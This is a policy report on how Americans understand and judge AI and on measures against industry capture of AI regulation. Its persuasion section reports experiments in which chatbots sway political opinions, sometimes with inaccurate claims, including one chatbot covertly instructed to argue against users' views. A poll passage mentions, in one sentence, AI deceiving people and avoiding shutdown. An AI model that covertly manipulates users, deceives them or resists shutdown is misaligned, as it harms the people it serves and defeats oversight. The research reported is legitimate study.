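In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults how chatbots work. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), published on Punya Mishra's blog, analysed the data. While 86% knew that chatbots write text and answer questions, only 28% chose the answer that a chatbot guesses which words should come next. Another 45% thought it looked up the exact answer in a database, and 21% thought it followed a script. Regular users were no more likely to answer correctly.

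The database answer is less wrong than it used to be, because many chatbots now search the web before they reply. But the model still composes the reply and can invent things, and only about half of respondents knew that.

A different mistake matters more for regulation. A third of respondents thought programmers had written rules for how the AI should write. If that were true, a company could find and delete the rule behind a dangerous answer, and it would know before release what its model would do. Someone who believes this may see no need for outside testing, or may assume that any harmful answer was deliberate.

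### What surveys found in 2026

Knowledge of AI, use of it, trust in it and support for regulating it are separate, so a survey that measures one is weak evidence about the others. The Rutgers researchers surveyed an online panel that people had chosen to join, then weighted the answers to match the population. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) used the Pew Research Center's panel, whose members are recruited at random. Pew Research Center (2026) asked a further question in June.

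| Measured | Question put to American adults | Result | Source and sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Are these 12 statements about AI accurate? | 48% correct on average | Rutgers University, July 2026, 5,154 people |
| Use | Do you ever use AI chatbots? | 49% do | Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026, 5,119 people |
| Mood | Does the increased use of AI in daily life make you feel more excited or more concerned? | 52% more concerned, 9% more excited, 37% equally both | Pew Research Center, June 2026, 3,488 people |
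| Trust in government | How confident are you that it can regulate AI effectively? | 67% have little or no confidence | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Trust in companies | How confident are you that they will develop and use AI responsibly? | 59% have little or no confidence | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Regulation | Strict regulation because of the risks, or minimal regulation to promote innovation? | 59% strict, 25% minimal | Rutgers University |

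In 2021, 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*. That share had risen by 2023 and has barely changed since, although far more people now use chatbots.

Other surveys give different answers. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) reports a poll by Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, in which 40% were excited about AI and 23% were concerned. Nearly two-thirds of Fathom's respondents used AI at least weekly, whereas half of Pew's never used a chatbot. The two polls may have defined AI differently or reached different people. Pew also asked about AI's increased use "in daily life", which may make people think more about intrusions than about cures for disease.

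Support for regulation extends beyond the United States. A survey of about 48,000 people in 47 countries, published in 2025 by the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG, found that 70% thought AI regulation was necessary. None of these questions mentions a downside of regulation. People who want "strict" regulation might change their minds if it meant higher prices or later releases of products they use. They might also disagree about whether "strict" regulation means audits, licences or a ban.

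Americans who want regulation don't necessarily trust the government to provide it. The share of Democrats with little or no confidence in federal regulation of AI rose from 54% in 2024 to 74% in 2026, while the share of Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican in between, and these answers probably reflect who was in charge, since the two parties' voters are unlikely to have learned opposite lessons about the technology. Support for strict regulation differs much less by party, at 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans in the Rutgers survey.

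### Does opposition come from ignorance?

Advertising the good uses of AI, as TechNet's campaign does, makes most sense if people are hostile to AI because they don't know enough about it. Researchers who study attitudes to science call this explanation the deficit model, and it has some support. Allum and colleagues (2008) combined 193 surveys from 40 countries and found that people who knew more science were slightly more favourable to it, though the link varied between fields. Fernbach and colleagues (2019) found that the most extreme opponents of genetically modified food scored lowest on science questions and rated their own understanding highest.

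Studies of AI mostly find that people who know more about it are less willing to use or trust it. Tully, Longoni and Appel found in 2025 that people who knew less about AI were more willing to use it, apparently because it seemed magical to them. Verí describes a test of 800 Israeli adults in which those who knew more about AI's place in society and how to judge its output trusted generative AI less.

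Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll of 2,000 American adults published by the Future of Life Institute, also linked knowledge to caution. Among respondents who scored high on its 16 questions about what AI can already do, 79% called possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. But high scorers were also keener on some benefits, such as curing diseases.

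The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and the scoring favours its case. Respondents earned points for knowing that AI can deceive people and take steps to avoid being shut down. Someone who follows warnings about AI would know both, so the score partly measures how much respondents have heard of the case for limits, which the score then appears to support. A fairer test would also include facts that supporters of faster development tend to know.

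The poll's results for people who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert are harder to dismiss. Of this group, 46% supported unrestricted development, compared with 39% of those with low scores. A company that asked people to rate their own knowledge could conclude that knowledge makes people favour its products, while one that tested their knowledge could conclude the opposite.

All of this evidence is correlational. People with more education tend to score higher on such tests, and may be more cautious for other reasons. To find out whether learning changes opinions, researchers have to teach people something and ask them again.

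### What citizens decide after learning more

Organisers of citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls choose ordinary people, usually by lot, give them briefings and experts to question, and have them discuss the issue in groups. In a deliberative poll, organisers also ask participants the same questions before and afterwards.

In 2019 Britain's data protection regulator helped commission two citizens' juries, with 36 members in total, on whether AI decisions should have to come with explanations. The jurors spent five days on four cases. They preferred an accurate system to an explainable one for diagnosing strokes and matching kidney donors, but wanted explanations in hiring and criminal justice. An opinion poll that asked whether AI should be explainable would probably have missed this distinction. The regulator used the findings in its guidance to organisations the following year.

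In March 2024, Taiwan's digital ministry brought together about 450 citizens online to discuss deceptive content, including advertisements that used deepfakes of famous people to sell fake investments. The participants supported requiring platforms to verify advertisers, and a law passed that summer required this. Fraud was already a major political issue in Taiwan, so the government might have acted anyway.

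Belgium's panel had less chance of influencing the AI Act. Its 60 members, all citizens, met over three weekends in early 2024 to write a vision for AI in Europe, but negotiators had settled the Act's main terms in December 2023.

Companies have also organised these exercises. In 2023, Meta paid for a deliberative poll on chatbots, which Stanford University ran with about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. In all four countries, most participants would let a chatbot seem human if users knew it was a chatbot. The share of American participants who thought AI's effects were positive rose by a few percentage points, to just over half. The change is small, but it runs against the idea that learning about AI always makes people warier. It may also depend on the briefing, because a weekend about chatbot design would probably leave a different impression from one about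 job losses or weapons.

### Who teaches the public

Schools have started to teach AI, often with help from the companies that sell it. In July 2025 Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic committed $23 million to a training academy run by the American Federation of Teachers, a union that hopes to reach 400,000 teachers. That September Estonia began giving AI tools to about 20,000 secondary school pupils, with OpenAI as a partner. Few school systems could build such tools themselves, and pupils will encounter chatbots whether or not their school provides them.

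The risk is that a course teaches people to use a product but teaches them little about how to judge it. A company has more reason to teach prompt writing, which gains it customers, than to teach people how to read its safety report. The Rutgers scores suggest that practice alone won't teach people to judge AI, since daily users were much more confident than other people but hardly more knowledgeable. *Elements of AI*, a free online course that the University of Helsinki and a Finnish consultancy have offered since 2018, does explain how AI works. More than a million people have signed up.

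Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, which took effect in February 2025, required companies and public bodies that supply or use AI systems to take measures to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. In the digital omnibus, the European Commission proposed that it and the member states encourage such measures instead of requiring them. The EU's data protection authorities advised keeping the duty on organisations.

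Even the original Article 4 would not have helped voters much. It covered people who operate AI systems at work, such as a recruiter who uses software to rank applicants. It could help that recruiter notice a biased ranking, but it would not help an applicant or a voter decide whether the law should allow the software.

### Can chatbots change political opinions?

Chatbots are a source of information about politics. Gottfried and colleagues found that 42% of American adults use them to search for information and 13% to get news. A developer could therefore use its own chatbot to try to influence what voters think of a proposed rule.

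AI can be very persuasive in one-to-one conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had British participants rate a policy from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rate it again. Talking with AI moved opinion about 13 points more than a non-political chat did, compared with about 8 points for elite debaters, 7 for professional canvassers and 5 for ordinary people. In a separate test, AI raised more than three times as much money for a charity as canvassers from a firm that had worked for that charity.

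The AI's main advantage was volume, which resembles information capture by excess. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers restricted the AI to human length and speed, it lost its lead over debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Participants could hardly tell which persuaders had given them false information.

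The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. And the participants had agreed to a political conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, which few people would start on their own.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested AI persuasion in more ordinary use. They recruited 3,160 American voters to use a chatbot they had built for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some voters had a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Others had an ordinary chatbot, and some of this second group had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

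The covert version moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by an estimated 1 percentage point, which could have been chance, while the open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader three-question scale, the covert effect was barely detectable, at about a tenth the size of the open one.

The covert chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw the subject mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. When basic income did come up, the chatbot typically spent 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People who encountered more of these remarks were no more persuaded. But users of the covert version were more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it.

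Comparing 1 point with 21 exaggerates the difference in lasting influence, because Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately. If that effect faded as fast as the one in Hackenburg's study, about 3 of the 21 points would remain after several months. The covert effect might fade too, but a company could keep its instruction in place for years. A developer could also train a model to be persuasive instead of only instructing it, which the experiment didn't test.

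Basic income was a sensible subject to choose, because OpenAI's Sam Altman chairs a nonprofit that has studied it and AI companies have an interest in how governments respond to job losses. It was also supposed to be a subject on which people's minds are easy to change. The result is therefore fairly reassuring about secret instructions, but less so about a chatbot that openly argues its maker's case to someone who has asked about an AI bill.

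A short warning can help protect people against political persuasion by AI. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some participants that companies or others can instruct a chatbot to persuade and that it may present only one side of an issue. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning cut the change in opinion by about half, a reduction of roughly two points on a 100-point scale, without a significant loss of trust in AI generally. Participants read the warning just before the conversation, so the study doesn't show that a lesson at school would still protect them years later.

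### What the data-centre votes show about voters

On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 US states decided 41 local measures on data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Stanciuc (2026), in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, reports that voters went against the industry on every measure except one in Harwood, North Dakota, where they rejected an extra review of industrial projects. Ohio had 21 of the measures. In Piqua, an Ohio city where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, residents also removed the mayor and two commissioners who had backed the project.

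Voters didn't need to know how an AI model works to reject data centres. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists energy bills, land use and local control among their concerns. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution, which Black environmental organisers had campaigned about for years. A Texas organiser quoted in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) said that rural voters connected school closures with the billions in public money going to data centres. People can see a closed school or a higher bill, and they have good reason to ask who benefits.

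Local measures tend to reach the ballot where residents are already angry, so the result doesn't measure national opinion. But the opposition is widespread. An NBC News exit poll found that 76% of voters would oppose a data centre in their community. In the spring, an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey had found 49% opposed and 21% in favour (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), which leaves 30% who took neither side. Opinion may have hardened over the summer, or the exit poll may have offered no middle option.

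People can also draw the wrong conclusions from the costs they see. An electricity bill can rise because of fuel prices or old power lines, and a data centre's taxes may keep a school open. Each town can refuse a data centre while its residents keep using chatbots that run elsewhere. A voter in Piqua could protect the town's interests well without settling whether the country should build fewer data centres.

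When costs are harder to see, voters can judge a policy by whether groups they trust or distrust support it. In 1988, Californians faced five complicated and competing ballot measures on insurance, and the political scientist Arthur Lupia surveyed 339 voters as they left the polls. Those who knew little about the measures, but knew which ones the insurance industry supported, voted much like those who had studied the details.

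This shortcut works less well for frontier AI. A voter who asks what the industry wants will find OpenAI's president and Anthropic paying for opposing campaigns. The names of the groups they fund, Leading the Future and Public First, don't mention either company. Trusted advisers are also scarce. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, university researchers were among the most trusted sources on AI safety, but one person in five trusted nobody. A household that doubts a claim about its electricity costs can at least look at its bill, but it has no way to check whether an unreleased model could help someone make a weapon.

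## Which measures could limit undue influence?

Voters can't check most of what AI companies tell officials, so limits on influence have to apply to the people and institutions that decide on voters' behalf. The best-supported remedy is to stop companies from choosing and paying their own inspectors. There is less evidence for rules on disclosure, job moves between government and industry, and companies' contact with officials. The Supreme Court reads the US Constitution as barring the most direct limits on election money. AI laws passed by December 2026 mostly concern audits, auditors' independence and fees for oversight.

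### Disclosure of meetings, drafts and funding

Disclosure can limit the influence of private lobbying and hidden sponsorship by letting journalists and opponents see who asked for what. A useful rule for AI would require officials to publish their meetings with companies and any wording the companies proposed. Such records would let researchers see which requests Governor Hochul accepted when she amended New York's RAISE Act. The European Parliament already requires members who lead work on a bill to list the organisations that gave them input.

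Disclosing a company's ties to decision-makers doesn't necessarily reduce its influence over them. Maine and West Virginia once required drug companies to report their payments to doctors, and Pham-Kanter, Alexander and Nair found in 2012 that these laws had little or no effect on prescribing. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency alone would curb industry influence. One thought that disclosing lobbyists' meetings with legislators would help only slightly.

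Disclosure is worth having despite its drawbacks because other rules depend on it. For example, nobody can enforce a ban on lobbying by former officials without knowing whom those officials met. Disclosure mainly takes staff time. The usual objection is that officials will hear less candid advice, or that conversations will move to places nobody records. One expert described dinners that stretched the limits on gifts "to their broadest definition".

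### Waiting periods and shareholdings

Waiting periods address the revolving door between government and industry. American law already bars senators from lobbying Congress for two years after they leave office, and senior officials from lobbying their old agency for at least one year. Both groups can still take a job at OpenAI immediately and advise its lobbyists.

Clients pay for lobbyists' connections. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012) found that lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator lost about 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. But banning officials from moving to industry can discourage good people from entering public service. Law and Long (2011) found that state utility commissioners had less expertise and served shorter terms in states with revolving-door laws. This could be a serious problem in AI, where few employers outside the industry need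 people who can test a frontier model. A narrower rule would temporarily bar officials only from joining companies whose models they had assessed, and would pay them while they waited.

A ban on holding shares removes a direct conflict of interest with less burden on officials, who can invest in a broad fund instead. The FDA limits its staff's holdings in drug companies. Federal officials generally may not work on matters that affect their own investments, but the government can waive this rule. In 2025 the White House gave David Sacks waivers to work on AI and cryptocurrency while he kept some related investments. The main objection to a ban is that recruits from OpenAI or Anthropic may own shares they can't easily sell until the company is listed.

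Governments could also train their ethics offices to check AI jobs for conflicts of interest more rigorously, which would be cheap. An academic told Wei and colleagues that these offices review AI jobs less rigorously than jobs in older industries because they don't know the companies or the roles.

### Election money after *Citizens United*

In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled that the government cannot limit what corporations spend on elections independently of candidates. A federal appeals court then struck down limits on donations to groups that only spend independently, which made super PACs possible. Under these rulings, Congress can't cap the spending of Leading the Future or Public First. It can still limit donations to candidates, forbid super PACs from coordinating with candidates, and require disclosure, which eight of nine justices upheld in *Citizens United*.

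Campaign Legal Center wants stronger rules on disclosure and coordination, and ultimately wants to overturn the legal framework that allows unlimited spending. Disclosure could reveal who funds nonprofits such as Public First Action. Overturning the framework would require either a Supreme Court reversal or a constitutional amendment, which needs the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. Maine's voters approved a narrower measure in 2024, a $5,000 limit on contributions to super PACs, but a federal judge blocked it the next year.

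Spending rules can affect who wins elections. Klumpp, Mialon and Williams (2016) compared states whose bans on corporate election spending ended with *Citizens United* with states that had never had such bans. They estimated that the ruling raised Republicans' chances of winning a state house seat by about four percentage points. Their estimate doesn't measure how much one industry's spending affects a particular law. Opponents of spending limits argue that spending on political argument is free speech, and that a cap could protect incumbents because they are already well known.

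### What the tobacco treaty restricts

Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco control convention requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial interests. Under its guidelines, officials should meet tobacco companies only when regulation strictly requires it, and in public where possible. They should also refuse partnerships and reject voluntary codes offered in place of law. These limits target private meetings, industry agenda-setting and the status companies gain from working with government.

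More than 180 parties have joined the convention, though the United States never ratified it. Compliance is uneven. In 2015 the European Ombudsman criticised the European Commission because most departments other than health did not publish their meetings with tobacco lobbyists. It is hard to tell how much Article 5.3 has reduced smoking, because countries adopted it together with taxes and advertising bans.

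Birhane and colleagues draw on campaigns against tobacco, drug and oil companies, including calls to separate public from private interests and to set binding rules for contact between government and industry. The main objection to copying Article 5.3 of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control is that its guidelines treat the tobacco industry's interests as irreconcilable with public health. But AI has large benefits as well as risks, and an official can't learn much about an unreleased model without talking to its developer.

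Governments could adopt the same procedure without accepting the premise behind it. Officials would publish the agendas and minutes of their meetings with companies, accept no hospitality and never treat a voluntary code as a substitute for law. Under that last rule, the accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 would be acceptable only if it didn't replace legislation. These rules would make conversations slower and more formal, which could matter in an emergency.

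### Levies and the record of drug fees

Public funding lets researchers and testers work without asking a developer for money or computing power. California's SB 53 set up a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. A levy shifts the cost to the industry without letting a company choose who tests it. Illinois and New York already make large frontier developers pay assessments toward the cost of administering their laws, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

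A 0.1% levy on revenue would raise $65 million a year from Anthropic alone, based on its August 2026 revenue rate of $65 billion a year. That is more than six times CAISI's 2026 budget.

Drug companies have paid fees to the FDA since 1992, and these now fund roughly two-thirds of its work on human drugs. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard drugs had fallen from about 27 months to 14 because the FDA could hire more reviewers. The office also found that a higher share of new drugs had been withdrawn for safety reasons since the fees began. Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster approvals saved at least 140,000 years of life, and that at most 56,000 were lost to unsafe drugs.

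The fees therefore probably did more good than harm, but they gave companies influence over how the agency worked. The FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry every five years, before Congress renews the fees. Until 2002, it couldn't spend the fees on monitoring drugs already on sale. An AI levy would be safer if the law set the rate by formula, attached no negotiated deadlines and let the regulator spend the money on monitoring after release. Even then, a regulator funded from AI revenue would have some reason to want that revenue to grow.

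### Pay and legal independence

Higher pay makes an agency less dependent on company experts and gives its staff less reason to leave. America's banking regulators set their own pay scales, and Congress gave the Securities and Exchange Commission similar freedom in 2002, after the commission had lost about a third of its staff in three years. Turnover then fell, though a weak job market probably helped.

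Paying 100 AI specialists an extra $150,000 a year would cost $15 million, more than CAISI's budget. The main objection is that OpenAI and Anthropic could still pay far more, though some specialists already accept lower pay to work in government.

Legal independence usually means that an agency's leaders have fixed terms and can't be dismissed without good cause. Such protection would have made it harder for the White House to push out CAISI's director after four days. However, it shields an agency from politicians more than from industry. The Civil Aeronautics Board was independent, yet Carpenter and Moss consider it the closest thing to a proven case of capture. Independence also makes it harder for voters to hold officials accountable. Since 2020, the Supreme Court has struck down protection from dismissal for the heads of two federal agencies.

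### Paid advocates for the public

When an electricity company asks to raise its prices, most American states pay a consumer advocate to argue the other side. Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2014) found that regulators in states with such advocates made decisions more favourable to household customers.

An AI advocate could do the same for one-sided comments and technical standards. Its office would read companies' submissions, hire its own specialists and reply. Governments could also pay consumer and worker groups for the hours they spend on standards committees. Wei and colleagues' interviews suggest that this help matters most before anyone has drafted a law, because the first draft sets how people see the problem. But more participation can slow a rule down, which is a drawback when models change every few months.

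Deciding what the public wants is a harder problem. Household electricity customers nearly all want lower bills, but an artist, a warehouse worker and someone worried about an AI catastrophe may want different AI rules. Paying several groups to represent these different interests would help. California's utility regulator, for example, reimburses groups that make a substantial contribution to its decisions.

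### Three designs that change who regulates

Some scholars would change the regulator itself. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed giving public interest groups a formal role. In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), Hadfield and Clark propose that governments license private regulators and require companies to hire one. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball proposes a similar but voluntary system.

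| | Ayres and Braithwaite | Hadfield and Clark | Ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who regulates | A public agency, watched by a public interest group | Competing private regulators | Competing private bodies |
| Must companies take part? | Yes | Yes | No, but those that do get protection from some lawsuits |
| Guard against leniency | The group can expose the agency or go to court | Government checks results and can revoke licences | Revoking a body's licence ends protection for all its clients |
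| Main weakness | The group may leak secrets or serve its donors | Regulators need their clients' business | A company can stay out |

Ayres and Braithwaite reasoned that a regulator often gets better results by cooperating with a company than by punishing every lapse, but that close cooperation makes it easier for the regulator to become too lenient. They therefore proposed letting a public interest group see everything the regulator sees, join negotiations and bring its own enforcement cases. Other groups could compete to replace it, which would make it harder for companies to capture. There is some support for this from workplace safety, where David Weil found in 1991 that federal inspectors inspected unionised workplaces more often and more closely than non-union ones.

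Hadfield and Clark are more worried that governments can't keep up with the technology. In their main example, the government wants to stop frontier models from helping terrorists make biological weapons. A panel of experts would license testing companies whose methods gave "high confidence" that a model wouldn't help. Each developer would have to hire one of these private regulators, and the panel would keep checking their results. The government might then oversee five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. The regulators could also attract investors and pay market salaries. Clark's company, Anthropic, would be one of their customers.

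Ball defends private governance partly because he thinks a central agency would be captured, and not only by AI companies. Doctors, lawyers and teachers could press it to protect their jobs, such as by requiring a licensed professional to review an AI's work. Ball thinks legislatures should settle such disputes in the open. Competing private bodies would give lobbyists no single target, but lobbyists could still target the commission that licenses those bodies. Ball would limit that danger by denying the commission broad power to make rules. He wrote the paper while a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes laws to set up such a system.

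### Would private regulators compete to be lenient?

Private auditors would probably be too lenient if the companies they audited chose and paid them and the government rarely checked their work. Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel (2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests in New York State. Private garages were more likely to pass a car when they had more competitors nearby, presumably because a driver whose car failed could go elsewhere for the next test.

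Changing who pays for an assessment can limit undue influence. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran an experiment with 473 factories in Gujarat, India, where each factory normally chose and paid its own pollution auditor. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment can't show which mattered most.

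*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses game theory to study how a government should pay private AI regulators. In its model, a careful regulator costs one unit more to run than a careless one, and some companies behave safely only if they see that their regulator is careful. The table shows each regulator's profit when the government pays 1.2 units.

| Regulator | Paid only for catching unsafe companies | Paid unless it misses an unsafe company |
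|---|---|---|
| Careful | −1, because it deters unsafe behaviour and has nothing to catch | 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 |
| Careless | 0, because it catches nothing | 0, because it loses the payment |

A bounty therefore rewards careless regulators, but regulators who can lose a payment benefit from being careful. If a careless regulator caught half of unsafe companies, the payment would have to exceed 1/(1 − 0.5²), or about 1.33 units. Very large payments, however, made regulators strict even where the risks were low.

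The scheme works only if the government later finds out what a regulator missed, so the government still needs its own experts. The model also assigns companies to regulators, so it doesn't cover what happens when a company can choose a lenient one.

Hadfield and Clark accept that private regulators might cheat to win business. They cite the credit rating agencies, which had no formal government oversight before the 2008 financial crisis, and the underfunded supervision of Boeing before its 737 MAX crashes. They also acknowledge that competition may fail if only two or three companies build a given kind of AI. Frontier AI is close to that situation, and losing OpenAI as a client could ruin a small regulator.

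Under Ball's safeguard, companies would lose their legal protection if another client of the same body caused a disaster, which gives them a reason to avoid a body known to be lax. But if one body certified both OpenAI and Google, a government might hesitate to revoke its licence. Assigning regulators to companies, as in Gujarat, deals with leniency more directly, but it would also stop companies from choosing their regulator, and Hadfield and Clark rely on that choice to reward cheaper and better methods.

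### Keeping industry out while learning from it

Almost every limit on contact with industry also reduces the information officials get. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that extra technical staff in Congress, some of them funded by companies, can make offices less likely to support the most extreme regulation. Those staff might be correcting bad ideas, serving their funders or both. Without them, an office might write a rule that doesn't work.

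Regulators could reduce the conflict by having developers supply facts but not make the decisions. A developer would have to tell the agency how much computing power it used to train a model, including for reinforcement learning. Officials and independent experts would then set the threshold and choose who tests the model. Developers could still criticise the draft in public, as Anthropic did with OpenAI's perplexity proposal. A company could still choose what to emphasise, but its influence would be easier to see.

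### What governments have adopted for AI

Illinois has gone furthest on audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The law requires auditors to disclose their conflicts of interest and describe their methods. The state's attorney general can read the full report, and the public gets a summary. But developers hire their own auditors, the same arrangement that produced many false reports in Gujarat.

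California has started to regulate AI auditors. CIO Dive reports that Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which covers how independent organisations assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of auditors. A June 2026 version of AB 1405 barred auditors from negotiating for a job with a company while auditing it, and from auditing a company in which they had a financial interest, according to CalMatters.

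These laws prepare for compulsory audits without requiring them. They also address an objection that trade groups raised against earlier bills, that AI auditing had no agreed standards or professional rules. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the version the committee considered in July gave businesses two of the seven seats on the commission that would write the standards. The others went to an academic, representatives of civil society and workers, the head of the state accountancy board and the attorney general. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about every industry that uses AI.

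SB 813 was originally closer to Ball's plan. Companies could have volunteered for certification in exchange for some protection from lawsuits, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). The July 2026 version offered no such protection. Virginia has ordered a study of independent verification, according to Fathom (2026), and Connecticut's legislature has passed a bill with a voluntary pilot, according to a later Fathom announcement.

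In Congress, the June 2026 draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would have tasked a federal centre with licensing independent verifiers, setting conflict-of-interest rules for them and suspending those that broke the rules. The FRONTIER Act, which is not yet law, kept the idea of licensing. Nobody has enacted the pooled funding for evaluators that Anthropic favours.

### How well each measure fits its channel

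The ratings in the table reflect evidence from other industries, because the AI laws are too new to have shown results.

| Measure | Channel it acts on | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of meetings, drafts and funding | Private lobbying, hidden sponsorship | Weak when used alone |
| Waiting periods | Revolving door | Mixed: connections are valuable, but bans may reduce expertise |
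| Bans on holding shares | Financial conflicts of interest | Little direct evidence, but a clear rationale |
| Limits on election spending | Super PACs | Moderate for election results, weak for policy |
| Restrictions on contact | Private meetings, agenda-setting, status | Weak, with uneven compliance on tobacco |
| Public funding and levies | Researchers' and testers' dependence on companies | Good for capacity, mixed for independence |
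| Higher pay | Reliance on company experts, revolving door | Weak to moderate |
| Legal independence | Political pressure on an agency | Weak against industry influence |
| Paid public advocates | One-sided comments and standards | Moderate, from electricity regulation |
| Formal role for public interest groups | Private deals between regulator and company | Moderate, from workplace inspections |
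| Private regulators chosen by companies | Officials' lack of technical knowledge | Weak, with good evidence of leniency in vehicle testing |
| Assigned auditors paid from a pool | Auditors' dependence on their clients | Strong, from a randomised experiment on pollution |
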